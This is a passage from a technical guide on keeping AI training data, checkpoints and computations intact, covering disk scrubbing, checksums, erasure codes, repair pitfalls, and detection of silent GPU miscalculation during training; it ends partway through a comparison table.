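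A third option is to respond to each error the scrub finds by reading faster or checking nearby sectors. In *Understanding latent sector errors and how to protect against them*, Schroeder, Damouras and Gill used the error records of about 47,000 NetApp drives to compare five schedules. When a full pass took 7 to 14 days, the staggered order found errors 10% to 20% (30 to 70 hours) sooner than the start-to-end order. Speeding up after an error helped very little by itself, because most of the further errors were close by and the normal pass would soon have reached them.

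The estimated gain from staggering depends on when the researchers assume the errors arose, because the logs record only when the system found them. When they assumed that errors arose independently at random times within the two weeks before detection, the gain fell to between 2% and 5%. They consider this assumption unrealistic because errors close together on a disk probably share a cause.

These results concern latent sector errors. Staggering within a disk would probably help less with silent corruption, because the average run of 3.4 corrupt blocks covers only 14 kilobytes. A run that short usually fits inside one segment, so sampling the other segments wouldn't find it sooner. Staggering across files looks more useful, because a faulty controller can corrupt many disks at once. If 1% of the shards in a corpus are damaged, checking 300 random shards has a 95% chance of finding at least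 one of them, long before a full pass ends.

How often to scrub depends partly on whether reading wears out a disk. Oprea and Juels assumed that it does, and simulated 100,000 disks with different rates of wear. The best schedule was close to one pass a month for the disks that wore fastest and one every two days for those that wore slowest. But in five groups of Google drives, each with more than 50,000 drives, Schroeder and colleagues found no link between how much a drive read or wrote and how many latent sector errors it developed. If reading does little harm, the main limit on scrubbing is the bandwidth it takes from other work.

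Disks that are normally switched off are an exception. Schwarz and colleagues estimated, from limited manufacturer data, that starting a disk wears it about as much as eight hours of running, so they recommended opportunistic scrubbing, which checks a disk when some other task has already switched it on. In their simulation of a one-petabyte archive, scrubbing each disk once a year greatly reduced data loss. Three scrubs a year reduced it to about one loss in a century, and more frequent scrubbing brought no further gain. The same approach suits an archive of checkpoints. When somebody loads a checkpoint whose check is overdue, the program can hash all of it and count that as its scrub.

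### Which AI files need rereading

No source here measured scrubbing on corpora or weights, so the schedules below are reasoning from how developers use each kind of file.

Some training programs make many full passes, called epochs, over the training data and read every shard each time. Each epoch works as a scrub if the program compares every shard with its checksum. Without that comparison, the read reveals only the errors that the drive reports. A fast checksum such as CRC32C is enough for these comparisons after one check with a cryptographic hash before the run. However, training machines often copy the shards to their own drives or keep them in memory, so later epochs test only those copies and the originals need a separate scrub.

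Large language models often train on most of their text only once. Files can be damaged between the last scrub and training, so the training program should check each shard as it loads it. This takes little computation, since a 60-day run over a 10-terabyte corpus reads only about 2 megabytes per second, and a spare core can check the next shard while the model trains on the current one. The program also needs a second location to fetch a shard from when the first copy fails the check, or the run will stop. After training, developers who may need the corpus for an audit or another run should keep scrubbing it.

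Old checkpoints benefit most from scrubbing, because almost nothing else reads them. Rereading a hundred one-terabyte checkpoints every month takes only 39 megabytes per second.

A machine that answers users' questions may keep the model's weights in memory for months, and scrubbing the file on disk does not detect or repair errors in that copy. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit faults, but it can't undo a faulty write by software. The serving program could check the file against the manifest, load it, and immediately hash the weights in memory. It needs this new hash because loading often splits or converts the weights, so their bytes no longer match the file. If the program repeated the hash every day, a mismatch would cast doubt only on the answers given since the last good check. The program could then repair the weights by reloading the file.

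### What storage services and file formats check by themselves

Cloud storage services already do much of this work. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, says its S3 storage service continuously inspects every stored byte and starts a repair at the first sign of degradation. S3 is designed for 99.999999999% durability a year, or "11 nines". If it met that goal exactly, a customer with 10,000 shards would lose one about every ten million years. Those shards would be much more likely to be lost or corrupted because somebody deleted a file, overwrote it with a bad version, or uploaded a copy that was already damaged.

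S3 has no record of what a customer meant to upload, so the customer still has to compare the files with a manifest. Until recently, this required downloading every file. In August 2025, AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content* (2025) announced a job that computes checksums inside the service for up to billions of files, including those in storage classes that normally require a slow restore. The job produces a report listing every file's checksum. The customer can choose among six algorithms, which include CRC32C and SHA-256 according to AWS's *S3ComputeObjectChecksumOperation*. If the manifest contains whole-file hashes, the job must use the "full object" setting, because the "composite" setting combines separate checksums for the parts of a file.

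File formats for models and training data differ in whether they store checksums and whether the loading software checks them. A safetensors file has no checksum. The loading software checks that the positions listed in the header fit the length of the file, so a truncated file fails to load, but a file with a changed weight loads without an error. PyTorch, the most common training software, saves checkpoints as zip archives with a CRC32 for each entry, but its loader doesn't check them by default. TFRecord, a format for training data, stores a CRC32C with each record, and its standard reader checks it. Developers who rely on a format's built-in protection should test it by changing one byte in a copy of a file and loading the result.

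### Copies, parity and erasure codes

Repair requires redundancy. The simplest kind is a second complete copy. Parity takes less space, since one extra block can replace any one lost block in its group. Erasure codes extend parity to handle several losses. A program turns m pieces of data into n pieces, stores them on different disks, and can rebuild everything from any m of them. With 10 data pieces and 4 extra ones, the data survives the failure of any four disks and takes 40% extra space, compared with 100% for a full copy.

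These schemes work best when a checksum shows which piece is bad. In a standard code with k extra pieces, a program can repair k pieces that it knows to be bad, but only half as many, rounded down, if it has to find out which ones they are:

| Scheme | Extra space | Bad pieces repairable with checksums | Without checksums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Three copies | 200% | 2 | 1 |
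| 4 data pieces and 1 parity piece | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 data pieces and 4 extra pieces | 40% | 4 | 2 |

If two copies of a file differ, at least one is wrong, but comparing them is not enough to identify which. With a third copy, a program can take a majority vote, but the vote fails if two of the copies were made from the same damaged file.

Lyrasis' *Checksum Verification*, the instructions for an archive service, describes a check that compares a stored file with its replica. If they differ, the operator first establishes which copy is valid and then uploads that copy again. A match shows only that the two files are identical. Lyrasis infers from S3's upload checks and durability that they also match the original upload. Comparing them with a hash computed before the upload would make that inference unnecessary.

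If two copies of a corpus or a model differ and there is no hash to check them against, it is often still possible to tell which copy is corrupt. A person can usually see which version of a text is garbled, and a weight of 10³⁸ is plainly wrong. If the two values of a weight are 0.500 and 0.504, nobody can tell which is correct, but the choice will rarely matter much.

A program can sometimes rebuild a good file from two damaged copies. If the manifest has a hash for every megabyte, the program takes each megabyte from whichever copy matches the hash. If the manifest has only one hash for the whole file, the program can try combinations of blocks from the two copies until the result matches. If the copies differ in five blocks and each block is intact in at least one of them, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible files, and hashing 32 versions of a one-gigabyte shard takes about 20 seconds.

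Where the copies are stored also matters. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found that, in one disk model, blocks with certain numbers became corrupt on many disks in different systems, probably because of a hardware or firmware bug. They suggest placing related blocks at different positions on each disk and writing important copies at different times. Storing copies of a checkpoint on different drive models behind different controllers would serve the same purpose.

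### How a repair can spread damage

A repair can destroy the last good copy of the data. Suppose three data blocks hold the numbers 5, 3 and 9. Their parity is 5 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 9 = 15. A program changes the first block to 12, and the system updates the parity to 12 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 9 = 6. But the disk loses the write, so the first block still holds 5. The new value is still recoverable at this point, because 6 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 9 = 12. Then a scrub recomputes the parity from the blocks on disk, gets 15 instead of 6, and overwrites the parity with 15. Every later reconstruction of the first block yields 5, so the 12 can no longer be recovered.

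Krioukov, Bairavasundaram and colleagues, in *Parity Lost and Parity Regained*, call this parity pollution. It also happens without scrubbing, when a write to one block makes the system recompute parity from a neighbouring block that is already wrong. In 2008 they used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events, to test combinations of protections against a single disk error. They then added error rates from the NetApp data for a group of four data disks and one parity disk:

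| Protection in addition to parity | Scrubbing | Estimated chance of loss or corruption in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.602% |
| Checksum beside the block | Yes | 0.041% |
| Checksum in the block above | Yes | 0.486% |
| Checksum in the block above | No | 0.153% |
| Checksum beside the block, address, file position and version numbers | Yes | 0.000% |

When each block's checksum was stored in its parent block, scrubbing tripled the estimated chance of data loss. The scrub in this model can't use those checksums, so it can recompute parity from corrupt data. A later read detects the loss because the block fails its checksum. The risk is smaller when the checksum is stored beside the block, but when a failure does occur, users receive wrong data without warning.

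Scrubbing is still useful despite these figures, because its main purpose is to prevent an old hidden error from coinciding with a new failure, and Krioukov and colleagues allowed only one error at a time. The lesson from the figures is that a scrub should use the same checks as an ordinary read. In the safest design, each data block carries a version number, and the parity block keeps a list of these numbers. After a lost write, the two copies of the number differ, and the higher one shows which data are newer. For checkpoints, a separate log of steps and hashes can serve the same purpose.

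Larger systems that keep copies on several machines have the same weakness. Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues (2017), in *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance*, tested eight such systems by introducing one fault into one block on one machine. Good copies remained on the other machines, so every system could in principle have recovered. In many cases the software crashed, lost data, or copied the damage:

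- In Redis, one machine leads and the others follow. The leader didn't notice its corrupt data and overwrote the followers' good copies with them.
- When copies in Cassandra disagreed, the software kept the value that came later in byte order. If the corrupt value happened to sort higher, it replaced the good ones. Cassandra also verified checksums only if the user had turned on compression.
- Kafka keeps a log of messages. After a checksum mismatch it assumed that a crash had interrupted the last write, so it deleted the bad message and everything after it. The machine with the shortened log could then become the leader, and the good messages were lost to users.

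The researchers contacted the developers of seven systems, and five acknowledged the problems, so current versions may behave differently. In a follow-up paper, *Protocol-Aware Recovery for Consensus-Based Distributed Storage*, Alagappan, Ganesan and colleagues (2018) fixed the problems in two of the systems, LogCabin and ZooKeeper, which then recovered safely with little loss of speed.

Similar mistakes are easy to make with training files. A synchronization script that always replaces older files with newer ones will spread the damage if a recent write corrupted a shard. A data loader that treats a corrupt record as the end of a shard drops all the good records after it. A training script that finds a bad hash in the latest checkpoint may treat it as a save interrupted by a crash and delete the checkpoint, even though only one of its 700 tensors is bad and another copy has a good version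 of that tensor.

A few rules prevent most of this:

1. Keep the damaged file under another name until the repair is complete.
2. Check the replacement against the manifest before copying it anywhere.
3. Write the replacement to a different disk, read it back, and compare it again.
4. Never compute a new hash or new parity from data that have just failed a check.

The disk that held the bad file may also need replacing. Enterprise disks rarely developed a first checksum mismatch, but those that did usually developed many more, so Bairavasundaram and colleagues suggest replacing an enterprise disk after its first mismatch. NetApp's system already recommended replacement after a single identity discrepancy.

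### How many old checkpoints to keep

Developers often keep only the last few checkpoints to save disk space. If a program writes one every 1,000 steps and keeps five, a problem that goes unnoticed for 6,000 steps leaves no checkpoint from before it began.

Keeping old checkpoints at increasingly wide intervals takes little extra storage. A run with 143 saves could keep those from roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 saves ago. If a problem began n saves ago, the latest checkpoint from before it is less than about 2n saves old, so restarting there repeats at most about twice the work done since the problem began. Storing only the weights for the oldest checkpoints saves more space. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cuts each one from about a terabyte to 140 gigabytes, but training cannot resume exactly from it.

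A program should delete an old checkpoint only after a newer one has passed a read-back check. Similarly, if a full scrub takes 30 days and the backup system overwrites its copies every week, a damaged file can replace every good copy before the scrub reaches it. At least one backup should therefore be older than the longest gap between scrubs plus the time needed for a repair.

Neighbouring checkpoints can't rebuild a lost one as parity can, because nearly every weight changes from one checkpoint to the next. The remaining option is to train again from the previous checkpoint with the same data and settings. Differences in rounding usually make the result close to the original but not identical, as Li's attempt to repeat part of Pythia's training showed.

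### What to do with a damaged shard

When a shard fails its check, the operator first pauses any job that could copy or delete it, then reads it again from a different machine. If the hash now matches, the stored file is fine, and the fault is probably in the first machine's memory, cache or connection. If the hash still doesn't match, the operator compares the file with a good copy to see what changed. Random bytes or a block from another file suggest a storage fault. A changed sentence that reads fluently suggests that a person or program edited the file, which the steps below don't cover because they assume accidental damage. Finally, the operator checks other shards that are on the same disk, behind the same controller, or written at the same time, since corruption clusters in all three ways.

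If a shard is found to be corrupt before training, the team can restore it from a good copy. If no good copy exists, they can download the shard again or rebuild it from its sources, then compare the new file's hash with the original. If a rebuilt file's hash differs, a content hash can show whether the text is still correct. If none of this works, they can leave the shard out and record the omission in a new version of the manifest. A one-gigabyte shard is 0.01% of a 10-terabyte corpus, so its absence will rarely matter unless it holds the only examples of some language or subject.

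During training, the log of data order shows whether the model has already trained on the damaged shard. If it hasn't, the operator can replace the file and continue. If it has, the operator can either accept the damage or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Accepting the damage is usually right when it is random and the text corpus is large. Ru and colleagues found little harm from 5% random noise, which is 500 times as much as one bad shard in 10,000. The developer can put the restored shard back in the queue so the model sees the correct text once, and record the change in the data's lineage.

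Going back to a checkpoint saved before the model read the damaged shard makes sense if the loss jumped when the model read it and hasn't recovered. It also makes sense if the damage was in an index and cut many documents in the wrong places, or if the dataset is small. In a fine-tuning set of ten shards, one bad shard is a tenth of the data.

How much training the developer must repeat after finding a corrupted shard depends on how the data was ordered. At two bytes per token, a one-gigabyte shard holds 500 million tokens. If the program reads the shard in one stretch, at 4 million tokens per step, the shard affects 125 steps, and a developer who finds the corruption early has little to repeat. If the program mixes examples from all shards, the bad examples are spread over the whole run, and going back to before the first one means starting almost from the beginning.

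**After training**, the developer mainly needs to find out whether the shard was damaged before or after the training program read it. If the program checked the shard's hash while loading it, its log records whether the shard was intact. The scrubbing log can also help. If the program read the shard on May 20 and a scrub on June 3 found it intact, the damage came later and didn't affect the model, so the developer only needs to restore the file.

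If the model was trained on damaged data, or nobody can tell whether it was, the developer can run targeted tests, which take less compute than retraining. The developer can compare the model's loss on the restored text with its loss on similar shards that were intact, and test any skill that depended heavily on the damaged shard. A short period of further training on the restored shard may fill a gap, but the resulting model needs to be tested again. Full retraining is hard to justify for one random shard out of thousands. It becomes reasonable when the shard made up much of a small dataset, when tests show real harm that further training doesn't repair, or when a scientific comparison requires a model trained on exactly the stated data.

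## Catching wrong arithmetic before it is saved into the weights

Scrubbing and repair keep a checkpoint exactly as the training program wrote it, including any mistake a faulty chip made before the save. Suppose a training step should change a weight from 0.500 to 0.499, but the processor returns 0.749. The program hashes and saves 0.749, so every later scrub finds a match, and a repair from another copy restores 0.749. No file ever contained 0.499, so comparing stored files cannot reveal the error. Catching it requires repeating the calculation or checking the result against a condition that must hold if the arithmetic was right.

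### How often chips miscalculate during training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two older figures that are still widely quoted. Google estimated that a silent computation error occurred every week or two while it trained its first Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions to such errors in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs.

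The most detailed record now comes from ByteDance, whose engineers presented two papers at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations while a model trains. In 35 million GPU-hours of production training, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only 3 of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number. Meta's six incidents all interrupted training, so the Llama 3 run may well have had more errors that nobody noticed.

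The errors come from a few bad devices. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices. As ByteDance removed the GPUs that AEGIS had caught, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. All of the incidents recurred on the same GPUs, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days. One GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

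Testing GPUs before use isn't enough, because many go bad later. In the other ByteDance paper, Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year, which the researchers attribute to wear in the circuits.

Standard tests also miss many GPUs that are already faulty. Lei and colleagues ran training ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. AEGIS caught all eight, while the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor, because ByteDance had already screened out machines with obvious faults. But training runs use the machines that pass this screening.

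A test can miss a fault because the fault appears only with certain operations and numbers, and even then only sometimes. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times, and it went wrong once. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, and the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from all of them to one in 100 million.

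These errors also look like software bugs. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, a GPU miscounted how many tokens to send to each part of a model. The program crashed later, with an error message that pointed to correct code. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps.

The two ByteDance papers disagree about whether memory is a source of errors. Zheng and colleagues say that error-correcting codes protect memory and that it didn't cause the errors they found. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory, which the error correction failed to report.

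### What a faulty chip does to the model

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers to compute the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights.

Ma and colleagues studied real faults on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. They set up the software so that healthy machines always gave identical results, so any difference was an error. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention layers' forward pass were wrong. Three machines made no errors in that test. The largest error in any one gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size.

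When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to that on the healthy one, while the weights drifted further from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights drifted quickly. On most machines the weights drifted at similar rates, regardless of how often the machine made errors. The first error seems to put training on a slightly different path, and ordinary training then widens the gap.

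Such drift isn't necessarily harmful. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several question-answering tasks. On OpenBookQA, the models from faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model on at most about 17% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 18.7% of the answers. But on another task, CosmosQA, the loss jumped on several faulty machines. On one, it jumped near the end of training and never recovered, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model.

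These runs were short and used one machine at a time, so they don't show how often a long run on thousands of GPUs would have such a jump. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

Real faults don't occur on demand, so other researchers inject artificial ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Of the sign, exponent and fraction bits in a bfloat16 number, only the exponent bits, which set the number's scale, measurably affected the loss when flipped.

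Errors in the forward pass mostly faded, but errors in the backward pass went straight into the gradient and from there into the weights. The gradient's norm (its overall length) was normally about 2, but faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

A model can recover from occasional errors. With one type of severe fault, the 60-million-parameter model reached these losses after 1,000 steps:

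| How often the fault occurred | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an exception to the rule that forward errors fade. An attention layer computes how relevant earlier tokens are by comparing a "query" computed from one token with "keys" computed from the others. Errors in queries and keys changed the loss only a little at first, but left the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps in the loss that soon faded. The size of a jump is therefore a poor guide to lasting damage.

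Injected errors may not resemble real ones. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit per value, and Xia and colleagues flipped four. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU for over three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that hardware faults are often much smaller than the flipped bit suggests. Injection shows which parts of training are sensitive, but it is less reliable at predicting how much damage a real faulty chip would do.

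### Comparing the weights of replicas

Large training runs usually keep several complete copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over its own group of GPUs. Each replica processes different text and computes its own gradient. The machines average these gradients, and every replica applies the same update. If the software always adds numbers in the same order, the replicas should stay identical to the last bit.

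This gives a cheap test:

1. At regular intervals, each replica hashes its weights after an update. Hashing the optimizer state as well catches errors that haven't reached the weights yet.
2. The program compares the hashes.
3. If one replica differs from the others, separate hashes for each tensor show where.
4. The operator removes the machine that holds that tensor and tests it.

With three or more replicas, a majority can show which one is wrong, as it can with copies on disk.

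Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this check in use. Poolside, an AI company, trained the larger of its two Laguna models, with 226 billion parameters, on 6,144 GPUs. During one run, its engineers identified one machine that was silently miscalculating and had caused the gradient norm to peak near 10⁶. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, which Poolside attributes to the smaller values inside the models trained in those runs. After the engineers isolated the machine, training continued through a short period of correction.

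The hashes also exposed software bugs that a checksum on the saved file would not have caught. The program that saved checkpoints converted two of the optimizer's settings to 64-bit numbers on one replica, while the others used 32-bit numbers, so that replica slowly drifted from the rest. Other mismatches came from operations that gave slightly different results each time and errors in how the machines exchanged data.

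The main weakness of this check is that it misses errors made before the gradients are averaged. Suppose four replicas should compute gradients of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for one weight, for an average of 0.2. A faulty chip turns the 0.3 into 40.3, and the average becomes 10.2. All four replicas receive 10.2, apply the same wrong update and produce the same hash. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this gap in an earlier proposal to compare checksums across replicas.

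The gap covers most of the arithmetic, because nearly all the calculation outside the optimizer happens before the averaging, and Poolside's optimizer took less than 1% of the time of each training step. Hashes can still expose a chip that makes errors before the averaging, because a chip with a permanent fault may eventually make one during an update too. Poolside's optimizer, Muon, probably makes this more likely because it multiplies matrices during the update, which can reveal a fault in a GPU's matrix unit. The more common AdamW optimizer needs only simpler arithmetic. Even so, Poolside reports the gradient norm as the symptom of its bad machine, and the norm can reveal a bad gradient when all the hashes agree.

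The check also works only if each replica computes the whole update. To save memory, many training programs have each GPU update only part of the weights and send the result to the others. Every replica then receives the same numbers, right or wrong, so comparing hashes can only reveal whether they arrived intact.

Comparing gradients before they are averaged wouldn't directly reveal wrong arithmetic, because each replica processes different text and should compute a different gradient. To detect errors this way, two replicas must process the same text.

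Errors can also occur when averaging gradients. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* shows that these errors make replicas drift apart, and proposes synchronizing their weights periodically. Lei and colleagues found no communication errors in their deployment, possibly because network links have several layers of checks. Synchronizing replicas can also spread damage, just as repairing a disk from an unchecked copy can.

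### Computing the same thing twice

Running every calculation twice would double the computation in training, but many programs already repeat some of it. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so the programs discard them and compute them again later. On a healthy GPU, the second result should match the first exactly.

AEGIS uses this repetition to catch errors. It combines all the values in a result into one short fingerprint with XOR, the operation RAID uses for parity, and compares the fingerprints from the two passes. An error usually carries through to later operations, so the system needs to check only the last result in each repeated chain. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents.

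A simple XOR fingerprint misses two flips at the same bit position in different values because they cancel out. Xia and colleagues add a second fingerprint that mixes in each value's position, which makes missing such errors less likely.

The repetition that needs no extra computation covers the forward pass, but the program computes most of the backward pass only once. Errors can therefore go undetected where Altenbernd and colleagues found training most sensitive to them. Some forward operations may not be repeated either, so *TrainSDC* computes every query and key twice. If the fingerprints differ, the program discards the gradient and repeats the whole step before it updates the weights.

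Repeating a calculation on the same GPU catches a fault only if the two runs give different answers. The ByteDance faults were mostly irregular enough for this to work. But one GPU in Zheng and colleagues' study was wrong every time in 64-bit arithmetic, and a chip like that could give the same wrong answer twice. Repeating the work on a different GPU avoids the problem.

Ma and colleagues propose doing this with an additional "shadow" replica. At each step, it processes the same text as one of the regular replicas, and the program compares the two gradients before averaging. With 100 replicas, this needs about 1% more GPUs and checks each replica once every 100 steps. If a faulty replica makes an error in a share p of its steps, the average wait until the shadow catches one is

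100 / p

steps. For a replica that errs in 1% of its steps, that is 10,000 steps. A shadow replica can therefore find a persistently faulty machine, but it will usually miss the first errors.

Another option is to repeat work only after something looks wrong. SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, does this in two stages:

1. It reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the replicas into two halves, giving both halves the same text. It hashes the data that pass between groups of layers and looks for a mismatch. If neither half has a majority behind it, a third group on spare machines decides.
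2. Operators remove the suspect machines and resume training. Away from the main run, the system replays the faulty step in more detail to find the first wrong tensor and the GPU that produced it.

SDCHunter's first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. Finding the exact GPU takes up to another hour. Diagnosis previously took days.

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter detected all the confirmed defective GPUs in their production data, while hardware diagnostic tools detected 30%. That set may leave out defective GPUs that SDCHunter missed, because the percentages in the comparison fit a set of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter had found in production. It detected 91% of injected faults, for which the researchers knew the right answer. SDCHunter also starts only after an alarm, and 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found gave no visible sign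 of failure.

### Checksums inside matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which has a convenient mathematical property. If C = AB, adding up each row of C gives the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B:

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. For example,

| A | B | C = AB |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

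The rows of the product C = AB add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives the same totals: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the check fails. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check adds little arithmetic because it takes only about n² multiplications, while the full product takes about n³.

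Rounding makes the check hard to use in practice. Near 1,000, bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number. If a row has 4,096 entries of that size, each rounded separately, the typical rounding error in its sum is about

(4 / √12) × √4,096 ≈ 74

so an entry that is wrong by 50 disappears in the noise. Ma and colleagues tried a checksum method on their faulty machines and couldn't detect errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest another explanation for this, that the faults lay outside the matrix multiplication units.

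GPUs usually add up the products in 32-bit numbers and round to bfloat16 only at the end, so Lei and colleagues avoided the rounding by having AEGIS compute its checksum from the 32-bit values. When they injected errors, the errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums based on bfloat16 results to detect them comparably well. In production, every incident that they located with a checksum was located with the 32-bit version.

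A failed checksum suggests an error but doesn't prove one, because the threshold has to allow for some rounding. AEGIS saves the few rows or columns it needs to repeat that part of the calculation, then repeats it when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports an error only if the repeated result differs from the original in at least one bit.

AEGIS has a similar check for the backward pass of attention. An attention layer assigns each token a set of weights that add up to 1, which determine how much it takes from each token it can see. In the backward pass, the layer distributes the incoming gradient according to the same weights, so the total must stay the same. Suppose two tokens have incoming gradients of 4 and 8. The first token takes everything from itself, and the second takes a quarter from the first and three quarters from itself. The outgoing gradients are then

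4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 and 0.75 × 8 = 6

which add up to 12, just like 4 and 8. If an error makes a token's attention weights add up to something other than 1, the totals will usually differ.

With all its checks on, AEGIS slowed training by up to 2.6% in tests on as many as 1,024 GPUs. In production, ByteDance applied the checksums to only a sample of the multiplications, which reduced the overhead to 0.86%. The checksums and related warnings detected 6 of the 18 incidents, fewer than the repeated calculations, partly because of this sampling.

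Checksums on matrix multiplication can also miss errors that occur in other operations. Of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, only four first showed errors in ordinary matrix multiplication. The other 19 first showed them in operations such as attention, normalization or moving data between parts of the model, although some of these include matrix multiplications too. The one faulty GPU that AEGIS is known to have missed in production made its error outside the main layers, where AEGIS had no checks. Companies may also be unable to add such checksums, because the multiplications that dominate training run in closed software from the GPU vendors, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* notes.

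### Watching gradient norms and attention logits

Most training programs already compute the gradient norm at every step, so watching it costs almost nothing. They use it for clipping, which limits the size of an update. If the norm exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies the whole gradient by

τ / norm

With a limit of 1 and a norm of 10⁶, clipping shrinks every part of the gradient to a millionth of its size. This prevents the faulty value from causing a huge update, but it also removes almost all the useful information from every other GPU. If the norm is infinite, the factor is zero and the program ignores the whole batch. Altenbernd and colleagues note that the optimizer then keeps moving the weights in the direction of earlier gradients. Because clipping can hide a fault in this way, the program should record the norm before clipping and raise an alarm if it isn't finite.

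The second useful signal is a sudden jump in the attention logits, the raw scores from comparing queries with keys. These scores normally change smoothly during training. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the operation that appears to compute them, the largest score jumped to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. They consider such a jump a strong sign of corruption, whereas ordinary training can also cause jumps in the loss or the gradient norm.

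Their own detector measures how much the optimizer is about to change the weights. It raises an alarm if the typical size of the change differs sharply from the previous step, and it becomes more sensitive when the gradient norm has also risen. The program then recomputes the step. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputing brought it back to 3.26. Detection slowed training by about 1%. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers chose faults with strong effects and switched them off during the recomputation.

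Xia and colleagues compared several methods on a model with the structure of Llama 3.2-1B. They injected a fault about once per step, far more often than real hardware would fail, and changed either 10 or 100,000 values each time.

| Protection | Slowdown | Increase in final loss, 10 values | Increase in final loss, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.017 | Training failed |
| Watching for jumps in the loss | About 0% | 0.017 | 0.115 |
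| Watching for infinite or invalid numbers | About 0% | 0.017 | 0.118 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 12.1% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| *TrainSDC* | 1.65% | About 0 | 0.0006 |

Monitoring the loss did not catch small faults. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector worked better against large faults than small ones, as expected of a method that looks for unusually large updates. Its slowdown here was also about twelve times what its inventors measured, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the implementation. *TrainSDC* slowed training of a second model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, by 6.76%.

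Besides computing queries and keys twice, *TrainSDC* compares how much the values grow from layer to layer on different GPUs. This comparison misses many errors. At the chosen setting, it caught 35% of the small faults and 85% of the large ones in the Llama model, and 15% and 67% in the Qwen model. In longer runs without faults, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

*TrainSDC* also makes errors in the backward pass less harmful. Gradients are usually tiny, so several bits of their exponents are 0, and flipping one of these to 1 makes the gradient much larger. The program multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which scales every gradient by the same amount, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left makes it 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻⁵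 and its exponent is 01111010, so the same flip makes it 65,536 times smaller, which does little damage. Scaling leaves the top bit at 0, so flipping that bit still produces an enormous number.

Zheng and colleagues found that watching the loss and gradient norm in production detected only 25% of defective GPUs. With injected faults, the two signals detected 16% and 17%, on average more than 100 steps after the error. Both are worth recording because doing so adds little overhead, but a curve that looks normal is weak evidence that the arithmetic was right.

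Each check covers a different part of the training step:

| Where the error occurs | Hashes across replicas | Repeated forward pass | Checksums in multiplication | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Miss it | Catches it in repeated operations | Catch it in covered multiplications | Usually misses it |
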